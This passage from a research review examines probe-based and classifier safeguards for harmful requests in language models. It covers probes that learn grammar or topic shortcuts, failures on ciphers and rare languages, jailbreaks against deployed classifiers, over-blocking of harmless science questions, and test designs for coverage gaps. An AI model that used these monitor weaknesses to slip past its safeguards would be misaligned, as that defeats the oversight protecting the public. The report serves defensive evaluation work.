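The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts and none of HarmBench, so a poor threshold can't explain all of these results. Grammar is a more likely explanation, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and the harmless Alpaca data mostly contain commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would produce roughly this pattern.

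Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they flagged at most about 17%. Some of the rewritten prompts may have been odd, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". But the drop after rephrasing is strong evidence that the probes relied on sentence structure. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

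Like the ticket probe trained only against homework, these probes were trained on harmless data that contained nothing close to a harmful request. The experiment shows that a probe trained this way is unreliable, even though at least three of the models could recognise harm when asked directly. When Wang and colleagues asked those three whether prompts were harmful, they identified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench and wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of the harmless prompts. No hazard was deliberately left out of training, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much worse the probes would do on a new subject.

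Better training data and prompts help somewhat. Fomin's probes, trained on many datasets at once, caught a larger share of HarmBench and of AdvBench when each was held out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a classification prompt to the end of each input before reading the activations, which raised Gemma's AUC by about 3 points across nine harmful datasets. For Qwen, it was unclear whether the classification prompt worked better than a neutral one. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

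### Tests with harmless twins

Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested a probe on pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and a similar form. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the probe's AUC was at least 0.996 on unrelated harmful and harmless prompts but only 0.590 to 0.690 on the pairs. The probe still did slightly better than chance on the pairs, but most of its success on the unrelated prompts must have come from differences other than harmfulness.

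Balani and Panda applied a similar test to the language results of Aziz and colleagues. They trained probes in English and tested them on translations. One set of probes learned from harmful and harmless prompts that differed obviously. The other used XSTest, a dataset of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and harmful counterparts. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5:

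| Language | Obviously different prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation can't fully explain the drops. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Aziz and colleagues are probably right that these models have some usable information about harm in less common languages, but their test made it look stronger than it is.

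The good results in French and Hindi may also overstate how well the probes generalize, because the probes were trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of those same prompts. A probe could score well by matching a translated prompt to its English original, without learning anything general about harm. The English score of 0.997 avoids this particular problem because Balani and Panda used cross-validation, which tests each probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. That score suggests that probes can learn finer distinctions when their training data includes difficult harmless examples.

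Maruyama and Pace's directions reached an AUC of about 0.9 even on an untrained copy of Olmo, whose activations could reflect little more than which words were in the prompt. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in several categories. An untrained copy is therefore a useful control, because a probe that does equally well on it isn't detecting anything the model has learned about harm.

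### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe can also appear to detect harmfulness when it is detecting that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the signal for harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the signal for refusal at the last token of the formatting that follows it.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", though the same push could make the model refuse when the question wasn't added.

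The separation also appears after further training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data such as Alpaca and Dolly. A probe at the last token of the request kept an AUC above 0.998. But at the end of the chat formatting that follows the request, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts fell to less than half its original size in many runs.

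Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, a probe that detects refusal could transfer well between familiar hazards, because the model has learned to refuse all of them. It would be least useful for a new hazard that the model doesn't refuse, which is where a safety classifier matters most. By contrast, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal. However, these categories include refusals for reasons other than danger, such as incomplete requests, so both findings may be right.

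*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined the signal specific to each of eleven harm categories, separate from a general harm signal. For some categories, adding this specific signal to a harmless request made the request appear harmful to the model. For others, the signal mostly encoded the topic. Ranking the categories by this effect gave nearly the same order in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that models have both shared and category-specific harm features. Transfer would then depend on which two hazards are involved.

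### Probes in Anthropic's production system

Probes can be useful even when they don't transfer to other hazard domains, because they add very little computation. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

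Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one alarming word isn't enough to trigger it. The training loss also gives more weight to the parts of an answer with high scores. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the introduction towards 0.5, because half the answers that begin this way are harmful. With the new loss, a stretch with an average raw score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one averaging −3, so the probe can score the introduction as harmless with little penalty.

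In the production system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's raw score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding another external classifier.

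During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87% from the first generation's 0.38%. Most of that fall doesn't come from the probe, whose clearest benefit is that it uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system.

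The system also resisted attacks well. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison, but nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

All the target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the activations as reflecting something like "this seems harmful", which suggests a general signal, but these tests can't show whether the probe would respond to fraud or ransomware. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which suggests that it partly detects the topic rather than the harm. Requests involving a new hazard never reach the larger model if the probe misses them, as with OpenAI's small first-stage classifiers.

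### Biology probes and keywords

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make such probes less sensitive to technical terms. Their probe averages the scores of the eight most suspicious 16-token stretches of a conversation, so a single mention of a pathogen has less influence. The training loss also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe's recall was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes.

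The probes were scored by log-space AUROC, a version of AUC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lower rates more weight. On Llama 3.1, the new probe scored 96.0 when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68.3 on a set of biology conversations, only some of which broke the rules. An earlier type of probe dropped from 93.4 to 19.6. Much of the difficulty is evidently in telling harmful biology from harmless biology.

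He and colleagues also created 448 harmless prompts containing alarming biological terms, such as a novelist's request for the name of a fictional disease. All the probes and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on these. Most of the probes also gave false alarms on conversations about the computer game *Plague Inc.*, in which players spread a virus.

The researchers also tested their approach on chemical weapons and on a general set of high-stakes conversations. They trained a separate probe for each domain, so good results there show that the method works outside biology, but not whether a biology probe detects chemical harm.

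For Llama and Gemma, the best activations to read also differed by domain, with attention layer outputs working best in biology and MLP layer outputs working best in chemistry. The models may represent the two hazards differently, but the difference could also come from the training data, since the biology set focused on disguised attacks and the chemistry set on single synthetic questions.

Another of their experiments shows that any probe is limited by what the model understands. When they encoded harmful biology requests in ciphers that the model couldn't read, the probe's AUC was only about 0.6. After they taught the model the ciphers, the unchanged probe's AUC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. A probe can therefore handle an unfamiliar form once the model understands it, but is unlikely to recognise a new technical hazard that the model doesn't understand.

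### An experiment that could decide the question

To find out whether two hazards share a harmfulness feature, researchers could train a probe on one and test it, unchanged, on the other:

1. Write harmful requests about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, each with a harmless twin on the same subject and in the same style. Use different writers or generators for the two hazards, so that a shared style can't produce the result.
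2. Train one probe on the chemistry pairs and another on the cyber pairs, using the same model, layer and token position. Leave all cyber text out of the chemistry training data, including harmless text.
3. Test both probes on new cyber pairs. Run the same test with a word-count classifier and an untrained copy of the model, to check for shortcuts.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction and with other hazards, since one pair may be unusually similar.

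If the shortcut checks stay near chance, the results would have fairly clear meanings:

| Chemistry probe's AUC on cyber | Its recall at the old threshold | Cyber probe's AUC on cyber | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A shared feature, with a threshold that carries over |
| High | Low | High | A shared feature, but the threshold needs resetting |
| Near 0.5 | Low | High | Separate features for the two hazards |
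| Near 0.5 | Low | Near 0.5 | No cyber-harm feature that a linear probe can read |

The false-positive rate on the cyber twins must also stay low. An AUC between these extremes would suggest partly shared features. Researchers could then measure how many labelled cyber pairs the chemistry probe needs to perform as well as a probe trained fully on cyber. A developer facing a new hazard would most want to know this number.

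## Separate biology and cybersecurity classifiers in deployed models

Companies that release powerful models have to guard against hazards in several domains before they know how far a classifier for one domain would cover another. Anthropic has given each domain its own classifier and rules in its Claude Fable models, and the domains have needed very different treatment.

### The classifiers at launch

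In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic did not release it to the public.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, which lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. If one flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. A fallback rate near 5% would be about 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, though the figures aren't quite comparable because a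 session can contain many requests.

Distillation means copying a model by training another one on its outputs. Someone doing this might ask for thousands of harmless worked maths solutions. A classifier trained to detect dangerous content would not flag these requests, however well it transferred between biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic also restricted requests for help with building frontier language models. At first it weakened Fable 5's answers without telling users. Interconnects criticised this as misleading, and by 11 June Anthropic had switched to a classifier like those for the other domains. It thus added a classifier for the new subject instead of relying on its existing ones to catch these requests.

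The cyber safeguards soon needed changing as well. A jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique in one domain, so it is weak evidence about other attacks and no evidence about other hazards.

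### Almost all of biology

Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 that the model's biology classifier would block many harmless questions. Anthropic had not finished working out finer rules, and waiting for them would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology let Anthropic release the model without that delay to people who wanted it for other things.

Finer rules are hard to write because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to cause harm can also describe their work as ordinary research, so a classifier can't rely on the purpose a user states.

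Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Suppose most dangerous biology requests score above 0.7, but a few well-disguised ones score as low as 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised requests through. A threshold of 0.4 would catch them, but it would also block the safety margin, which here is every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

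Raising the threshold would shrink this margin but let some disguised requests through. Anthropic instead retrained the classifier on new data generated from a constitution it had rewritten with comments from internal and external experts. The update of 7 August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users can now get Fable 5's help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 as of that update), so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

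Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give the recall before or after the change, so the 85% reduction could have weakened protection noticeably or hardly at all.

Because the launch classifier blocked nearly all biology, it would also catch biological hazards its developers had never thought of, as long as the request looked like biology. Each exemption in the new constitution weakens that protection slightly, since an unforeseen hazard might resemble an exempt use. The exemptions are probably worth it, but they make the classifier depend more on its developers anticipating every hazard.

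### Four categories of cyber request

Blocking all of cybersecurity would have caused much more trouble. Secure coding, debugging and fixing known flaws are everyday work for programmers, and defenders want to scan their own code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit. In a post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic therefore divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
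|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a vulnerability into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
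| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, security training | Allow |

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The work can look exactly like a real attack. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a classifier can't establish either from the text. The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, because Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more than defenders.

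The low-risk category overlaps considerably with the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Developers can't use biology as a model for deciding what a cybersecurity classifier should block. Whether a vulnerability is too dangerous to help with depends partly on what other tools can find, since an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if a free scanner gives the same answer. Publishing a vulnerability can also make people safer because software companies can then fix it, while a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous has no equally quick fix.

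The comparison with other tools also means that a request can change category while its text stays the same. Anthropic gives an example in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks: Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been rated serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. A classifier that follows this policy faces concept shift whenever the available tools improve, and its developers have to relabel old training examples.

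Anthropic also says the cyber classifiers are not meant to cover general financial crime, or fraud and scams that don't involve malware or some other cyber element. A fake invoice that only asks for a bank transfer therefore falls outside these classifiers, even if it contains the same lies as one that installs spyware, which is a prohibited use. Separate classifiers cover some of the out-of-scope subjects, though Anthropic doesn't say which.

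Anthropic leaves fraud to safeguards other than its deployed cyber classifier, even though fraud is about as close to cybersecurity as another hazard can be. This may be the clearest sign of how little transfer Anthropic expects, or wants, from that classifier.

### What outside testers found

Soon after the launch, independent testers couldn't fully measure Fable 5 because other models kept answering in its place or the system refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

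Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of these were science questions. The 8% figure depends on the mix of tests as much as on the classifiers.

Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on the science test GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lost points come from questions that Fable 5's safeguards refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the test. Anthropic's older chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 26% of GPQA's chemistry questions.

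Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It also reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined rate of 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15% of tasks. The 35% may come from a different count or setup.

None of these tests was designed to measure false positives by subject. A small personal study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to do so with 120 multiple-choice questions from the exam-style test MMLU. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects:

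| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included ones about natural selection in giraffes, how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture, and how muscles recover after intense exercise.

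The 36% depends on which subjects the study happened to include. Only the rates for individual subjects mean much, and even those are rough. A classifier that flags 18% of computer security questions would have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 15. The study emphasizes that high-school biology fared worse than virology, but a gap of 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The study also notes that Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so its results describe them only as they were when tested.

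Calling the blocked biology questions misfires is a little unfair, since Anthropic meant to block almost all biology at the time. The chemistry and medicine results are more informative. A question about phases in a mixture has nothing to do with weapons, and was most likely blocked because it sounds like chemistry. The launch classifier's false alarms therefore spread from biology to neighbouring subjects but not, in this sample, to distant ones.

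The spread may indicate which unfamiliar hazards the classifier would catch. It would probably have flagged an unforeseen hazard involving plant toxins, because it flagged almost everything on nearby topics. The study gives no reason to expect the same for ransomware, but it can't rule this out because all its computer security questions were harmless.

Differences between the tests probably explain why no computer security questions were blocked on MMLU, while Vals AI saw near-total refusals. MMLU consists of textbook questions, and Anthropic lists education as a benign use. A cybersecurity test that requires a model to carry out an attack or find new vulnerabilities would fall mostly into the categories that Anthropic blocks.

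### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic revised the cyber rules for Fable 5.1 in September but left the biology safeguards unchanged. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cyber safeguards built like Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system. A probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity, and a language model checks what the probe flags.

The training data began with a set of exchanges that broke the cyber rules. Anthropic modified these to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added attacks written by automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. These steps make the classifier better at recognising different forms of cyber misuse, but none of them covers another hazard domain.

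The main policy change allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that programmers write. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable version that users receive. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the program's format is a rough indication of which of them is asking.

For Fable 5, Anthropic had aimed to block any search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't easily find. A good classifier should therefore have blocked some source-code requests in July that it should have allowed in September. On a July test set with its original labels, correctly allowing those requests in September would count as a miss.

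The new classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test of cyber coverage. With scores this high, the test can't measure further improvement, and it includes only harms from the prohibited and high-risk cyber categories. For a separate test of searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to select examples from real traffic and had a language model grade them. This is better than relying on synthetic prompts, but the sample excludes any harmful requests the probes missed, so recall may look higher than it is.

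Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for a model that is better at cyber tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, the general-access model scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards triggered on tasks with no cyber content. The safeguards must have affected at least about 5% of the tasks, and probably more, since the fallback model can solve some of the affected tasks too.

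Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has the same division. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new system card, also says the two versions differ only in their safeguards, mainly in these two domains.

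### Other reasons to keep classifiers apart

Anthropic would have good reasons to use separate biology and cybersecurity classifiers even if transfer between the two domains were excellent. The separation therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on biology fails on cybersecurity, though that may be true.

One reason for separate classifiers is that vetted biologists and security teams apply for access through different programmes, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that organisations in the cyber programme get reduced safeguards so that they face fewer interruptions when protecting systems they are authorised to work on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says security teams can now apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including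 Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Separate classifiers let Anthropic permit a vaccine laboratory's questions about viruses while still blocking its requests for help with hacking, which would be hard with a single classifier and a single score. They also let Anthropic use verified identity to decide which rules to relax. This matters because a classifier can't check a user's claim to have permission, and Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

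Under this arrangement, transfer can be a nuisance, because a biology classifier that also flagged hacking would keep interrupting security teams that had already passed Anthropic's checks. Anthropic would want to train the biology classifier to ignore hacking, much as it trained its chemical-weapons classifier to ignore ransomware. The company has not disclosed whether it has done so for Fable.

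The choice of fallback model can also differ by domain. In August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, but in September, flagged cyber requests on Fable 5.1 went to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. Opus 5 might have been a poor choice for cyber requests, since it produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials in Anthropic's Firefox test. The fallback model limits how much help a flagged user can still get. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 came from the fallback model.

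Separate classifiers are also easier to revise and audit. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August and its cyber rules in September, and each time it could leave the other classifier unchanged. Its risk thresholds also differ between the two domains. For biology and chemistry, the threshold depends on whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, or replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. For cybersecurity, it depends on whether a model only assists with attacks or can carry them out by itself. With separate classifiers, an auditor can compare each one with the threshold it is meant to address.

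The drawback of separate classifiers is that a company can leave one off while the others run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap of this kind.

OpenAI also has small first-stage classifiers for areas such as biology. But using separate classifiers doesn't mean a combined one would work badly. Anthropic's earlier system covered four kinds of weapon with few false alarms, and Mo and colleagues' single guard model nearly matched their group of specialist models. Classifiers with separate rules may also share much of their internal workings, because probes for different domains can use the same model's activations.

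Developers have several reasons to keep each classifier within its own domain and few to extend it, so the way they deploy classifiers is weak evidence about whether transfer happens by default. It is better evidence about how much transfer to expect from a finished product. Fable 5.1's cyber coverage test measured the recall of the cyber safeguards on cyber harms, but not how many of those harms the biology classifier would have caught. Anthropic could measure this by running the biology classifier on the same harmful examples.

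## How to measure coverage gaps before deployment

A coverage gap is a hazard, wording, format or product in which a classifier misses what it should catch. Running Anthropic's biology classifier on cyber requests would measure transfer between two hazards the company already knows about. Developers can't write test prompts for a hazard nobody has thought of, but they can simulate one by removing a known hazard from the training data, retraining the classifier and measuring how much of that hazard it still catches.

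### Listing the hazards

The developer first needs a list of hazards, divided into subcategories as in HaloGuard's constitution. The list should include hazards outside the classifier's scope, such as fraud for a chemical-weapons classifier, so that the test covers them.

The next step is to label every training example with its hazard. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort their training and test prompts into eleven categories of harm, plus one for everything else. They were training chat models to refuse harmful requests, but guard-model data can be labelled the same way. Seven categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these seven made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

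After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in those seven categories and 16.5% in the rest. Counting training examples can therefore suggest where to look for gaps, but it doesn't reliably predict gaps in any single category. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share of the training prompts, at 0.9%, yet the models gave no harmful answers about it.

### Removing a hazard completely

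Deleting the examples labelled "fraud" leaves a good deal of fraud in the data, some of it in sibling categories, such as phishing under cybersecurity or fake charities under "other harms". A sibling category like these probably explains much of LEG's perfect transfer to misinformation. The developer should decide what counts as a sibling before seeing any results, since every extra deletion is likely to make the classifier look worse.

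Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues dropped any training example whose prompt also appeared in their validation or test data, which removed between 263 and 282 of 10,931 examples, depending on the model. This step catches only exact repeats. To catch rewordings, a developer can compare the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and keep each cluster of similar prompts entirely in the training or the test data. With synthetic data, it is easier to track which question each example came from and keep all of that question's paraphrases and translations together.

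When developers remove a hazard from the training data to test generalization, they also need to decide whether to keep harmless examples on the same topic. If they remove investment scams but keep questions about legitimate investments, the classifier may learn that investments are safe. Removing both simulates a hazard that nobody foresaw. Keeping the scams but labelling them "harmless" simulates a hazard that the developer deliberately put out of scope, as Anthropic did with ransomware. Running both versions would show how much the "harmless" labels reduce recall.

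No version of the test removes a hazard from pretraining, so the results probably overstate how well the classifier will detect hazards that are new to the world. Including a few obscure hazards in the list would help.

### The hold-out table

The developer trains one classifier on all the hazards and, for each hazard, another on all the others, then tests every classifier on every hazard. The table shows what the results might look like for four hazards, using invented recall figures. The last column gives the false-positive rate on harmless content similar to the hazard left out of training.

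| Left out of training | Chemical weapons | Biology | Cyber | Fraud | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 96% | 95% | 96% | |
| Chemical weapons | 82% | 95% | 95% | 96% | 6.0% |
| Biology | 96% | 77% | 95% | 96% | 9.0% |
| Cyber | 97% | 96% | 40% | 91% | 0.5% |
| Fraud | 97% | 96% | 93% | 71% | 0.7% |

This classifier would protect poorly against an unforeseen hazard that resembled cyber, since it catches only 40% of cyber requests without training on them. It catches 77% of biology requests without training on biology, but it also flags 9% of harmless biology questions, so it may be reacting to any mention of science. The 71% it catches on fraud, again without training on that domain, is better evidence of generalization because it comes with few false alarms. When fraud is in the training data, leaving out cyber lowers recall on fraud from 96% to 91%, which suggests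 that the classifier learns something about scams from phishing.

Testing ten hazards would take eleven training runs. Another ten runs, each on a single hazard, would show which hazards the transfer comes from. Transfer between two hazards may be stronger in one direction than the other, as Hoover and colleagues found with business rules and safety.

The developer has to fix the threshold before testing, using only harmless traffic and the hazards still in training, because a new hazard would come without labelled examples. Recall at the best possible threshold is still worth reporting in a separate column. If recall is 40% at the fixed threshold and 90% at the best one, without more false alarms, a few labelled examples would fix most of the problem.

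People need to check the labels in the test data, because labeling errors can hide coverage gaps. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether their models' answers were harmful, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 answers. The verdicts matched the human labels on 93% of the answers, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements GPT-4o-mini had labeled a harmful answer safe. If a developer used such a judge to select the harmful test items, it would tend to miss the subtle ones, and the classifier's recall would look higher than it is.

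### How many test prompts a claim needs

Suppose a classifier has 98% recall on nine hazards and 58% on a tenth. Its average recall is (9 × 98 + 58) / 10 = 94%, even though it misses about two in five requests about the tenth hazard. If only 5% of the test prompts concern that hazard, recall over all the prompts is 96%. A developer therefore needs to report recall for each hazard separately, along with the lowest score.

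Thirty independent prompts per hazard are enough to distinguish 98% recall from 58%. The developer could investigate any hazard for which the classifier misses five or more of the thirty. Under this rule, the developer would needlessly investigate a hazard with 98% recall about three times in 10,000, and would overlook one with 58% recall less than once in 1,000.

It takes many more prompts to show that a classifier has no serious gap. If its true miss rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is 0.99ⁿ. This is 5.004% for 298 tests and 4.954% for 299. So a developer who sees no misses in 299 tests can claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. The number needed rises quickly for stricter claims and falls for looser ones:

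| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a good classifier will often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a miss only 22% of the time. A developer can allow one miss by using 473 prompts, or two by using 628, but has to choose the length in advance. Repeating a failed test until the classifier passes weakens the claim. A classifier with a miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing once and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

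The same arithmetic applies to false positives. To show that a classifier flags fewer than 0.4% of the harmless prompts that resemble hazardous ones, an evaluator needs to test 748 such harmless prompts and get no flags.

All these numbers hold only if the tests are independent, and rewordings of the same question aren't. Suppose a test set has thirty versions of each of ten questions, and the results for two versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the 300 prompts by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 19 independent tests. If the classifier misses none of the prompts, we can claim only that its miss rate is below about 15%. Sharma and colleagues' 5,681 held-out attempts covered just ten questions, so the same caution applies to them.

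The claim also holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose one language model wrote all 299 prompts, and a tenth of real requests are in a kind of slang that the model never uses. The classifier could pass the test and still miss half of those requests, which alone would give it a miss rate of 5%.

A miss rate understates the chance that someone who keeps trying will get past the classifier. At a miss rate of 1%, a person who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may need fewer attempts. But a company that logs flagged requests can close the account long before the 69th, so it is worth measuring how quickly the company reacts as well as what the classifier catches.

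### Languages, formats and products

A classifier can pass in English chat and fail on the same hazard in Swahili or in an agent's record of actions. Ten hazards, eight languages, four formats and three products make 960 combinations. Testing them all takes 287,040 prompts at 299 per combination, and still takes 28,800 at 30 per combination.

The developer can test fewer prompts by choosing combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Here 80 combinations are enough, or 2,400 prompts at thirty each. This would find a gap that appears whenever two conditions meet, such as fraud in Hindi, but could overlook one that also requires a particular format. The developer can then use the larger samples for the combinations where a miss would do the most harm.

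Most of these prompts can be translations or reformatted versions of existing ones, since the labels don't change. Harmless prompts need to be translated and reformatted too, because a test of recall alone would have missed HaloGuard's many false positives in Indian languages.

### Estimates that need few or no labels

Before release, a developer may have many unlabelled prompts from an earlier model or a small trial. Several methods use these prompts to estimate how well a classifier will perform, but all of them can fail badly when the correct labels change and the prompts don't.

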